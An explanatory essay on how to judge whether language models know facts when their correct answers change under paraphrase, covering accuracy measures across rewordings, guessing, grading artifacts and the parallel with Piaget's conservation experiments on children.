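# Attributing knowledge to language models whose correct answers vanish under rewording

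## The question and the terms it uses

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when it is reworded. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. The two answers are conflicting evidence about whether the model knows what the capital of Germany is.

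The Berlin and Hamburg example is hypothetical, but recorded cases look much the same. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested BERT, an early Google language model, on the maker of DirectX, a piece of Microsoft software. BERT's top prediction for the blank in "DirectX is developed by ___" was Intel. When "created" replaced "developed", its top prediction was Microsoft.

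There are three ways to read a pair of answers like this. The model may know the fact but fail to produce it under one of the wordings. This is concealed competence, in which someone or something fails a test despite having the competence tested. Or the correct answer may be a false success, produced without the competence the test is meant to detect, perhaps because Berlin is the German city that appears most often in the model's training text. Or the model may have partial knowledge. It might link Germany to a handful of large cities, with Berlin usually ranked first, or hold the fact in a form that only some sentences retrieve.

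These readings lead to different predictions about further questions. If the model's competence was concealed, it should answer Berlin to most other wordings and to questions that depend on the same fact. If Berlin was a false success, the model should also give it where it is wrong, such as when asked for the largest port in Germany. If the model has partial knowledge, its correct answers should be patchier. A single pair of answers is compatible with all of these readings, so settling the dispute requires more evidence.

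### From prompt to answer

A language model takes a prompt, the text that a user or experimenter gives it, and splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words). It converts the tokens into lists of numbers, passes these through many layers of arithmetic and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A chatbot picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. BERT fills a gap anywhere in a sentence instead of continuing from the end, but it also gives each candidate word a probability.

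In the DirectX case, BERT gave Intel a probability of roughly 35 per cent and Microsoft 11 per cent with the wording "developed by". With "created by", Microsoft stayed at about 11 per cent and Intel fell to 10, which put Microsoft ahead by less than a percentage point. Microsoft was already BERT's second choice under "developed by", and the rewording changed the answer mainly by making Intel less likely. It therefore seems a stretch to say that "created" brought out a fact that "developed" had hidden.

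Chatbots usually sample, which means that they draw each token at random, with the odds set by the model's probabilities. A model that gives Berlin 90 per cent and Hamburg 10 will therefore name Hamburg about once in ten tries, even when the question is worded the same way each time. To study the effect of wording, researchers must first remove this source of variation. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, a study of thirteen models, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) switched sampling off, so that any change in the answer had to come from the change in the question.

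Most claims about what models know rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers and a scoring rule. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced LAMA, one of the first benchmarks for factual knowledge. LAMA stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (Steve Jobs, place of birth, California) and turns it into a sentence with a gap. The score depends on how highly the model ranks the right word against every other word in a fixed vocabulary. The part of LAMA that Jiang and colleagues used has 41 relations, each with up to a thousand subject-object pairs. Each relation has only one hand-written sentence pattern, so the score measures only how well the model does with that pattern.

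It can also give credit for answers that don't depend on the subject of the question. French is the correct answer to more than half of the items about people's native language. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0 per cent, while the smaller version of BERT, with the hand-written patterns, scored 31.1 per cent.

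Comparing answers across wordings only makes sense if the wordings mean the same thing. A paraphrase is a rewording meant to keep the question's meaning and correct answer unchanged. Two questions can have the same answer without being paraphrases. The answer to both "What is the capital of Germany?" and "In which city does the Bundestag meet?" is Berlin, but a person could easily know one and not the other. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) requires paraphrases to have the same truth conditions and to raise no new sub-questions. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) adds that the people, places, times and numbers in the question must stay the same.

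Whether a rewording meets these conditions is partly a matter of judgement. Faghih and colleagues had a model write the paraphrases, discarded any that shared 80 per cent or more of their words with the original, and then ran two automatic checks of meaning, one of which tested whether each version logically implied the other. Human annotators looked at about 1,250 of the surviving pairs, and agreement that the two questions meant exactly the same thing ranged from 92 to 98 per cent across the four benchmarks. That agreement is good, but a few apparent wording effects could still be due to changes of meaning.

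Sentences with the same meaning can differ in difficulty. *Hallucination-R1* uses paraphrases with double negatives, nested clauses and archaic phrasing, but requires that the correct answer stay the same. A model that fails on one of these may have the fact but fail to parse the sentence. The sentence then carries an auxiliary demand, which means that it requires an ability other than the one being tested.

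### Competence and performance

The question draws on a distinction from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in actual situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an idealised speaker unaffected by memory limits, distraction and slips of attention. Real speech is full of false starts and sentences that change direction halfway, so linguists have to infer competence from imperfect data. Chomsky also warned that speakers' own accounts of what they know may be mistaken, so asking them does not solve the problem.

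If competence is a kind of knowledge, as this definition holds, then calling a model competent assumes that it knows something, which is the point in dispute. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid this assumption by defining performance as how closely a system's behaviour fits a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Neither definition presupposes a mind. Whether a system that is competent in this sense also knows anything depends on which definition of knowledge one accepts.

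Millière and Rathkopf use two students to show how performance can misrepresent competence. One cheats in an exam and gets the answers right without having learned the material, which is a false success. The other has learned the material but fails out of anxiety, which is a case of concealed competence. Teachers take both possibilities for granted, but according to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who study language models apply the distinction almost exclusively to successes and seldom ask whether a bad score conceals competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of failure, in which a child is tested on whether she understands that other people can hold mistaken beliefs and answers wrongly only because she did not understand the experimenter's wording.

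The phrase "ideal conditions" needs a limit, because otherwise a defender of the model could excuse any failure by blaming the conditions. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gave BERT a background passage along with the question. BERT's answers improved mainly when the passage contained the answer or allowed BERT to reconstruct it. Such passages help too much, so success with them is weak evidence of what BERT had stored beforehand. A clearer sentence or more time to work is different, because it removes an obstacle without supplying the answer. "Suitable conditions" is probably the better phrase, and much of the disagreement over fragile answers is about which conditions are suitable.

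It also matters what the model is supposed to be competent at. People move quickly between saying that a model knows a fact, understands a principle and can do a task, but these claims need different evidence. Fierro and colleagues follow a standard division in philosophy between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. Understanding a principle doesn't fit neatly into either category, since it involves applying one idea correctly across new cases. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) suggests that people look for understanding because it is a better sign of robust competence than a record of past successes.

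A model can state a rule and recognise a violation of it, yet fail to follow it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. Asked to complete an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said no. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats results of this kind as a façade of comprehension. Queloz and Beckmann reply that something real lay behind it, and that behaviour alone cannot show whether the right mechanism was missing or was present but overridden.

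A knowledge attribution is the claim that a person or model knows a given fact or understands a given principle. The claim that a model can do a task is weaker in one respect, because the model may succeed in many ways, including by shortcuts. If a model gives a wrong answer when a question about a fact is reworded, it is unclear whether the model can retrieve that fact. Testing whether a model understands a principle also requires new problems, because correct answers to every paraphrase of one problem would be weak evidence.

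### One result, two verdicts

People cite the same fragile result both to credit a model with knowledge and to dismiss it, as the early work on BERT shows. Jiang and colleagues collected alternative sentence patterns from Wikipedia and picked the best one for each relation, which raised the larger version of BERT from 32.3 to 39.4 per cent on LAMA. They concluded that any one prompt sets only a lower bound on what a model knows, because a better prompt may always retrieve more. Cao and colleagues ran the same kind of model on the same benchmark, with patterns that Jiang's team had collected, and measured a similar gain, from 30.4 to 39.5 per cent. They attributed the gain to better guessing.

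Cao and colleagues found that, for the relation between people and the places where they worked, BERT scored 40.3 per cent with the pattern "was born in" and only 11.0 per cent with "used to work in". The two patterns are not paraphrases, and the first did better because the words BERT favours after it match the common answers in the benchmark. They then built a second dataset in which every answer to a relation occurred equally often, and accuracy with the hand-written patterns dropped from 30.4 to 16.5 per cent. That is still far more than BERT would score by always giving the same answer, since the most common answer covered under 2 per cent of items on average. BERT was therefore using the subject's name, either to recall a stored fact or as a hint to the answer.

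A single study can reach both verdicts. Faghih and colleagues found that some models could answer up to 30 per cent more questions if a correct answer under any one wording counted, and took this as a sign of knowledge that the original wording had not elicited. They also found that many correct answers disappeared under at least one rewording, and took this as a sign that benchmarks overstate what models have mastered. Their models are not the newest, but *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) also found effects of phrasing in open-weight models of 70 to 120 billion parameters, where scoring each answer option by its best paraphrase narrowed the gap between results in English and Spanish.

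Whether we credit a model with knowledge matters to anyone who relies on its answers. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor who consults a model about an unusual case and must decide how far to trust its diagnosis. She asks once, in her own words, and no benchmark contained that wording. Asking again in different words can help her if the model knows the answer in most cases where it fails, but if its correct answers are mostly guesses, rewording only gives it more chances to guess.

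Faghih and colleagues tried something close to this by having models paraphrase a question before answering it, with mixed results. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4 to 41.8 per cent while its wrong answers stayed at about 50 per cent, which looks like a small amount of recovered knowledge. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent because it declined to answer far less often. It got a smaller share of the questions it attempted right than before, so more guessing would explain the rise in correct answers at least as well as better recall.

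Some philosophers regard fragility as a reason to doubt that a model ever had the capacity. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) illustrate this reasoning with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor begins to suspect that the student cheated or memorised answers, because real understanding of arithmetic should have carried over to the other tests. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that it is sometimes right to conclude that a model lacks a capacity, but only when no equally good explanation of its failure is consistent with its having that capacity.

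Research on children is the closest precedent, because developmental psychologists have long had to interpret cases where a child fails a task and then passes it under a different framing. Framing here means everything about how the experimenter presents the task apart from its logical content. The psychologists' best-known dispute concerns conservation tasks, which test whether a child understands that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. The dispute forced both sides to say what evidence would distinguish hidden understanding from a lucky answer. The comparison is limited because experiments on people rely on assumptions about how people generally work, and Millière and Rathkopf see no prior reason to expect those assumptions to hold for language models. For example, a child who can explain a rule can usually follow it, but GPT-4o's poem suggests that the same inference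 is much less safe for a model.

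## Measuring how far correct answers depend on wording

Comparing a model's answers to two wordings of a question can show that rewording changes the answer, but not how often. To measure that, and whether rewording makes more answers wrong than it corrects, researchers ask the model every question in a benchmark in several wordings and score each answer separately. The four common ways to summarise these scores can give results more than twenty percentage points apart for the same model and benchmark.

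### Four measures

Suppose a benchmark has N questions, each with an original wording (j = 0) and k paraphrases (j = 1 to k). Let c(i, j) be 1 if the model answers wording j of question i correctly and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | (1/N) Σᵢ c(i, 0) |
| Mean accuracy over paraphrases | (1/N) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ c(i, j) |
| Any-correct accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ c(i, j) |
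| All-correct accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ c(i, j) |

Any-correct accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly under at least one of the wordings tried, and all-correct accuracy is the share it answers correctly under every one. Mean accuracy always lies between the two. Some researchers count the original wording as one of the wordings tried, which makes little difference when there are many rewordings.

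Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) made an early measurement of this kind in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They assembled 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "originally aired on" and "premiered on" for a television series and its network, and had BERT and several related models choose from a list of possible answers. The larger version of BERT was right on 48.1 per cent of the facts with the original pattern, 65.7 per cent with at least one pattern and 29.5 per cent with all of them. Elazar and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of pattern pairs for which a model gave the same answer, right or wrong. Even on facts that BERT never got right, its answers agreed in 48.1 per cent of pairs, so giving the same answer across wordings is weak evidence of knowledge.

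### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models each have a mean accuracy of 80 per cent over five paraphrases. The first has an 80 per cent chance of being right on every question and every wording, with each answer an independent draw. It would get all five wordings right on 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, of the questions and at least one right on 1 − 0.2⁵, or nearly 100 per cent. The second answers the same 80 per cent of questions correctly in every wording and always gets the rest wrong, so its all-correct and any-correct accuracy are both 80 per cent. Someone who asks one question once has the same chance of a correct answer from either model. Asking again in other words and taking the most common answer would help with the first model but not with the second.

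Real models fall between these extremes. Let p be the share of all suitable wordings of a question under which the model answers correctly. Mean accuracy estimates the average of p across questions, all-correct accuracy the average of pᵏ, and any-correct accuracy the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The last two depend on k, the number of paraphrases the researchers tried. If a model answers a question correctly under one wording in ten, that question has a 41 per cent chance of counting as any-correct with five paraphrases and an 88 per cent chance with twenty.

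*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes the same problem for repeated attempts at one prompt. As the number of attempts grows, the share of tasks solved at least once approaches the share that the model has any chance of solving. The paper recommends reporting the share of tasks that a model solves with at least a given probability. Applied to paraphrases, this would mean reporting how many questions a model answers correctly under, say, at least 80 per cent of the wordings, a measure that is less sensitive to the number of wordings tried.

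Another option is to split the variance of the right-or-wrong scores into two parts, as *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) does. The first is the variance of p, which reflects differences in difficulty between questions. The second is the average of p(1 − p), which reflects how scores on the same question vary with its wording. *Brittlebench* defines brittleness as the second part's share of the total. Both of the 80 per cent models above have a total variance of 0.16, but brittleness is 100 per cent for the model that draws at random and zero for the other.

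### Results for thirteen models

Faghih and colleagues report all four measures for nine open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters and four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. Their benchmarks include samples of 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts with short answers, 511 from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, and 989 from GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems. The GSM8K questions had an average of 8.44 paraphrases each. The last column below covers the questions a model got wrong in the original wording and gives the share it got right under at least one paraphrase. All figures are percentages.

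| Model and benchmark | Original | Mean | Any-correct | All-correct | Failed originals recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 49.2 | 25.0 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 96.5 | 70.0 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3 8B, SimpleQA | 3.5 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.8 | 29.6 | 51.0 | 13.1 | 33.0 |
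| Llama-3 8B, GSM8K | 77.8 | 71.4 | 91.4 | 39.3 | 64.2 |

Faghih and colleagues give two figures for the share of GSM8K questions that GPT-4.1 answers correctly in every wording, 70.0 and 87.2 per cent. The lower figure is more credible, because they also found conflicting answers on 26 per cent of the questions that GPT-4.1 got right in the original wording. GPT-4.1's mean accuracy was 89.7 per cent. If its success on each wording were independent, it would answer about 40 per cent of questions correctly in every wording. If it always solved the same questions regardless of wording, the share would be 89.7 per cent. The 70.0 per cent figure lies between these, so there are many questions GPT-4.1 always gets right and a sizeable group on which its success varies.

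The original and mean columns are close together partly because gains and losses cancel out. On SimpleQA, Faghih and colleagues compared each original answer with the majority verdict across wordings. GPT-4.1 lost 11.3 per cent of the questions it had got right and gained 7.2 per cent of those it had not. It had originally got fewer than half the questions right, so the losses and gains each came to a little over 4 per cent of the benchmark, and its accuracy changed by a tenth of a percentage point.

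Across all the models, including versions that reason before answering, the share of failed questions that a model recovered ranged from 0.3 to 20 per cent on SimpleQA, from 22 to 45 per cent on TruthfulQA and from 38 to 74 per cent on GSM8K. It is natural to read the stronger models' recoveries on GSM8K as evidence of concealed competence. A model that solves 94 per cent of school arithmetic problems can evidently do the arithmetic, and its few failures look like slips. The TruthfulQA figures are harder to interpret because many of its questions set a popular belief against its denial, which leaves few plausible answers.

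Faghih and colleagues describe any-correct accuracy as an approximate upper bound on a model's latent knowledge and all-correct accuracy as its reliable knowledge. The way these scores are calculated doesn't guarantee either description, because lucky guesses can raise any-correct accuracy and a single faulty paraphrase can lower all-correct accuracy.

### Guessing

Any-correct accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly in at least one wording, rises with the number of wordings even for a program that guesses. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a program that picks at random is right 25 per cent of the time on any one wording, but over five wordings it is right at least once on about 76 per cent of the questions (1 − 0.75⁵). A model could therefore reach an any-correct accuracy of 76 per cent on such a test without knowing any of the answers.

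The usual correction for guessing on a single wording assumes that a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance c of being right each time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) uses this assumption to separate correct answers due to knowledge from those due to luck. Accuracy a is then K + (1 − K)c, so K = (a − c)/(1 − c). For any-correct accuracy over k wordings, the chance of at least one lucky guess, 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ, replaces c. With five wordings and four options, that chance is about 0.76, so an any-correct accuracy of 90 per cent gives K = (0.90 − 0.76)/(1 − 0.76), or about 58 per cent.

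This correction assumes that each guess is independent and equally likely to be any of the four options. A model that always picks option B when guessing gains nothing from extra wordings, so its any-correct accuracy from guessing stays near 25 per cent. A model that rules out two options and guesses independently between the others reaches 97 per cent. Researchers could measure the effect of guessing directly by including multiple-choice questions about invented people, which a model can only answer correctly by luck.

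Faghih and colleagues avoid multiple-choice questions and argue that luck matters little when a model writes its own answer. A model that knew only that the capital of France was a city would have thousands of names to choose from. But models don't guess evenly among the candidates, and in Elazar and colleagues' test, always giving the most common answer for a relation achieved an all-correct accuracy of 23 per cent. Requiring success under every wording therefore doesn't rule out lucky guesses either.

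Lucky guesses are much less likely to succeed on SimpleQA. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, attempted 79 per cent of the questions when allowed to reason first. It was right on 1.1 per cent in the original wording and on 4.7 per cent under at least one paraphrase. Blind guessing that succeeds so rarely cannot explain GPT-4.1's any-correct accuracy of 49.2 per cent. It is less clear whether guessing explains the 11 points that GPT-4.1 gained over its original accuracy, since a model with more background knowledge also makes better guesses.

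Models differ greatly in how readily they guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes guessing to training and tests that reward it over admitting uncertainty. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions that deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. The rate excludes lucky guesses because they count as correct answers.

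In November 2025 Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate of guessing, 28 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, followed by 48 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 at high effort and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times Haiku's, or above 84 per cent. Suppose that one guess in twenty is right and that a model decides separately for each wording whether to guess. Over five wordings, a model that guesses 84 per cent of the time would guess correctly at least once on about 19 per cent of the questions it doesn't know, compared with about 7 per cent for a model that guesses 28 per cent of the time. The same rise in any-correct accuracy would therefore be better evidence of hidden knowledge in Claude 4.5 Haiku than in GPT-5.

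The same rate, calculated from Faghih and colleagues' SimpleQA results, gives some support to their reading. When the models failed to answer correctly in the original wording, GPT-4.1-mini gave a wrong answer rather than none 95 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 81 per cent and GPT-4o only 30 per cent. If most recoveries were luck, GPT-4.1-mini should have recovered the largest share of its failures, but it recovered 8.8 per cent, against 20.4 for GPT-4.1 and 16.3 for GPT-4o. What a model had learned evidently mattered more than how often it guessed, although that learning could include knowledge that merely improves its guesses.

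### Noise, faulty paraphrases and strict grading

Even when a model isn't guessing, a correct answer can disappear for reasons unrelated to how well the model understands the new wording. One reason is sampling. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes between 10 and 34 per cent of the variance in output on creative tasks to it. Sampling may well cause less variance on factual questions, but a researcher who draws one answer per wording will still mistake some of it for an effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they treat their estimate of brittleness as an upper bound.

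Faghih and colleagues dealt with the problem by switching sampling off. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) instead repeated each wording. They asked both models 15 questions about bird flu, each 30 times in one wording and 30 times in each of five reformulations, then scored how similar in meaning the answers were. GPT-5's answers were more similar across reformulations than across repeats of one wording, while Gemini 3 Flash's were about equally similar in both cases.

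GPT-5 more likely appeared steadier on reworded questions because of averaging than because of the rewording itself. Dalla Pria and colleagues compared single answers in the repeats but averages of 30 answers in the reformulations, and averaging removes much of the noise. They also measured similarity rather than correctness, so two nearly identical answers could still differ on the fact that matters. The basic design is sound, though, and a version that scored correctness would show how often to expect answers to switch between right and wrong when the wording stays the same.

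Paraphrasing also risks changing the question, the answer format or the scoring, all of which *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires to stay fixed. In Faghih and colleagues' check of GSM8K, human annotators disagreed with the automatic filter on 7.6 per cent of the pairs they looked at. Even a low rate of such errors can greatly reduce all-correct accuracy. If 4 per cent of paraphrases had a flaw that changed the answer, and the flaws fell at random, about 29 per cent of questions with 8.44 paraphrases would have at least one flawed paraphrase. That could account for nearly all of GPT-4.1's shortfall on GSM8K.

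Some of this seems to have happened. Mean accuracy on GSM8K was 3 to 6 points below original accuracy for every model, weak or strong, as one would expect if a few paraphrases could not lead to the expected answer. Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with only those paraphrases that both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 accepted as equivalent. The share of questions on which a model's original verdict differed from its majority verdict fell from 3.1 to 2.0 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7 to 1.4 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed near 12.7 per cent for GPT-3.5. They conclude that their findings don't depend on the filter, and the gap between any-correct and all-correct accuracy did remain substantial, but filtering removed a third to a half of this particular instability for the strongest models.

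The sharpest dispute is over grading. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring methods that reject valid answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. When they scored Google's Gemma-2 by the probability it gave to each answer option, its accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model judged whether Gemma-2's written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

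This is good evidence that rigid scoring can create very large wording effects when the model's answers have barely changed, but it doesn't show that the answers are stable. The standard deviation across templates measures variation in the benchmark average, so it can be small even when individual answers often change. If each answer independently had an 80 per cent chance of being correct, a model's score on 1,000 questions would have a standard deviation of only about 1.3 points. Hua and colleagues' human graders provide a better test. They marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates, and 73 per cent of the questions received the same verdict every time. The figure was 88 per cent on SimpleQA and 52 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

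Hua and colleagues conclude from these figures that templates hardly affect correctness. Yet when humans graded the answers, the verdict changed between templates at least once for 27 per cent of the questions. Some of these changes probably come from guessing, especially on GPQA, where a small model answered very hard multiple-choice questions.

Their templates also varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question itself, so their results don't contradict those of Faghih and colleagues, who reworded the questions. Rigid matching doesn't explain Faghih and colleagues' results on factual questions either, because they accepted a verdict only when at least three of four judge models agreed on it.

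### Changing only the name

Real sensitivity is easier to isolate when the rewording is very small. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, changed only the name of the person or thing in the question. They built a dataset, RedirectQA, from Wikipedia's redirects, which take a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. It has 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of questions, where one question uses the article's title and the other uses an alternative name. One model they tested, Pythia-12B, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used Guetta's pseudonym, Jack Back.

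All thirteen models that Nishida and colleagues tested changed between right and wrong answers on some pairs. Differences in spelling, such as "J M Coetzee" for "J. M. Coetzee", had the least effect. Aliases and abbreviations had a much larger effect, and initialisms were especially difficult. Common misspellings and incorrect names generally fell in between. The pattern was much the same when they reworded the rest of the question, so a single awkward sentence pattern is unlikely to be the cause.

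In a preliminary test on 14,489 pairs from another dataset, Pythia-12B was right with both the main and the alternative name on 4,285 pairs, wrong with both on 6,775, right only with the main name on 2,821 and right only with the alternative on 608. Any-correct accuracy was 53 per cent and all-correct accuracy was 30 per cent. There were nearly five losses for every gain, whereas GPT-4.1's losses and gains on SimpleQA were roughly equal. An alternative name makes the question harder because the model must also recognise whom it refers to, so it is debatable whether the two versions are still the same question.

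Nishida and colleagues then tested whether models store facts separately under each name. For ten models with public training text, they counted how often the text mentioned each entity under any name and how often under the name used in the question. If facts were stored separately, only the count for the name used should predict accuracy. But the total count also predicted accuracy after they controlled for the count of the name used. The partial correlations for Pythia-12B were weak, at 0.14 for the total and 0.07 for the name, but the total predicted accuracy in all ten models. This suggests that what a model learns about a person under one name is partly available under others.

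A model could still fail with an unfamiliar name because it doesn't connect that name to the familiar one. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B directly whether pairs of names belonged to the same entity, it scored 52 per cent on a measure where chance is 50. Failing to connect names cannot fully explain the errors, though, because the model recognised initialisms and long names about equally well, yet its factual answers stayed correct more often with long names.

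### Newer models

How much models have improved since Elazar and colleagues tested BERT in 2021 depends on the task. Of the questions GPT-4.1 answered correctly under at least one wording, it answered about half correctly under every wording on SimpleQA and 73 per cent on GSM8K. The larger BERT's share was 45 per cent, although SimpleQA is much harder than BERT's test and offers no list of answers. Letting a model reason before it answers also helps. With reasoning, the share of TruthfulQA questions that Qwen-3 32B answered correctly under every wording rose from 44 to 70 per cent. The share it answered correctly under at least one wording rose less, from 76 to 88 per cent, so the gap between the two narrowed.

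Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models from 2025 on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using three kinds of paraphrase. The most harmful kind lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 0.38 percentage points and GPT-5's by 5.66, but they ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look more fragile than in ordinary use. Typos and similar damage to individual words lowered accuracy more, by 6.5 points for Opus and 9.3 for GPT-5. Opus's small average loss under paraphrase is encouraging, but gains and losses on individual questions could still be offsetting each other, as they did for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA.

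*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by counting only the items that a model gets right in both forms, which is all-correct accuracy with two wordings. In its April 2026 tests, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini both scored 98.7 per cent on logic problems reworded in the passive voice. When the rewording replaced "if A, then B" with its logical equivalent "if not B, then not A", GPT-5.4 scored 93.8 per cent and GPT-5.4-mini 72.4 per cent. Recognising that equivalence takes a step of reasoning, so the smaller model's failures may come from weak logic as much as from sensitivity to wording.

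## Children's failures that disappeared when the question was put differently

In conservation tasks, the psychologist Jean Piaget found that young children get simple questions about number wrong, and he concluded that they lack the concept of number. From the 1970s, other psychologists kept the logic of his tasks but changed the framing, and found that many children of the same age could succeed.

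### Piaget's number task

In the standard version, as Gelman (1978) describes it in *Cognitive Development*, an experimenter lays out a row of ten red checkers and a row of ten blue ones, with each red checker opposite a blue one. The experimenter asks whether there are as many in one row as in the other, and the child usually says yes. The experimenter then spreads out the red row while the child watches, and asks about the number again. Eight-year-olds say the number is still the same. Five-year-olds typically say the longer row has more.

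To get the second answer right, a child has to see that spreading the pieces out does not change their number. Cara (1990), in *Modeling the child's development of cardinality*, lists three ways to work this out. The child may imagine pushing the pieces back together to restore the match, notice that the longer row also has wider gaps, or reason that nobody has added or removed anything. Piaget believed that children younger than about seven lack the mental operations this reasoning requires and judge by how the rows look.

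A wrong answer shows that a child lacks a concept only if any child who has the concept would pass. Gelman points out that researchers tended to assume this without saying so. They gave the same task to children of different ages and concluded that those who passed had the capacity and those who failed lacked it, as if no other task could test for it.

Piaget's own method was less crude than this. He wanted children's reasons as well as their answers, and he described a middle phase in which they waver. Cara gives the example of children who say that the quantity is unchanged after one rearrangement and deny it after an equivalent one. But Piaget held that a child who consistently chose the longer row lacked the concept.

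In *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, Gelman and Baillargeon (1983) wrote that nobody seriously questioned the reliability of these failures, since many researchers had replicated them, and that the dispute was entirely about how to interpret them. Researchers studying language models often start from a weaker position, because they must first rule out sampling noise and faulty paraphrases.

### The naughty teddy

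James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson, in *Conservation Accidents* (1974), suggested that children misjudge what the experimenter wants to know. An adult deliberately makes a row longer in front of the child and immediately asks a question about number. People usually talk about what they have just been doing, so the child may take the question to be about length. In a passage that Cara quotes, they write that the experimenter "refers behaviourally to length although he continues to talk about number". On this account, a child who says that the longer row has more is correctly answering a question about length, which the experimenter did not mean to ask.

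This explanation predicts that children will do better if the row gets longer without the experimenter seeming to intend it. McGarrigle and Donaldson tested 80 children aged four years two months to six years three months. They tested every child under two conditions on four kinds of problem: rows with equal numbers of counters, rows with unequal numbers of counters, objects of equal length, and objects of unequal length.

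The experimenter first showed the child a teddy bear in a box and explained that it was naughty and sometimes escaped to mess up the toys. In the intentional condition, the experimenter asked the child to compare the rows, said "Now watch", lengthened one of them and repeated the question. In the accidental condition, the experimenter asked the same opening question, then acted alarmed, took the teddy out of its box and swept it over the nearer row, moving the counters. The teddy changed the framing of the task, but the final question had the same words in both conditions.

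Fifty of the 80 children conserved in the accidental condition and 13 in the intentional one. Cara's figures for the separate problems show a smaller gap. With equal rows of counters, 54 children answered correctly after the teddy's intervention and 33 after the experimenter's. The average success rate over all four problems was 71.9 per cent in the accidental condition and 33.7 per cent in the intentional one. The totals of 50 and 13 are lower than the counts for equal rows, presumably because a child had to succeed on several problems to count as conserving.

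The order of the conditions also mattered a great deal. Cara reports that, with equal rows, 80 per cent of the children who started with the teddy answered correctly in their first condition, but only 35 per cent of those who started with the intentional condition did. When the children switched conditions, 55 per cent succeeded with the teddy and 47.5 per cent without it, so the gap shrank from 45 percentage points to 7.5. Children who had already decided what the question was about probably kept that reading, which fits McGarrigle and Donaldson's explanation. Figures averaged over both orders therefore understate how much the framing affected children new to the task.

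McGarrigle and Donaldson didn't ask the children to justify their answers, because they thought more conversation with the experimenter could influence what the children did next. This was a reasonable precaution in a study of how conversation misleads children, but it left them with no direct evidence of why a child gave the right answer.

### Repeating the experiment

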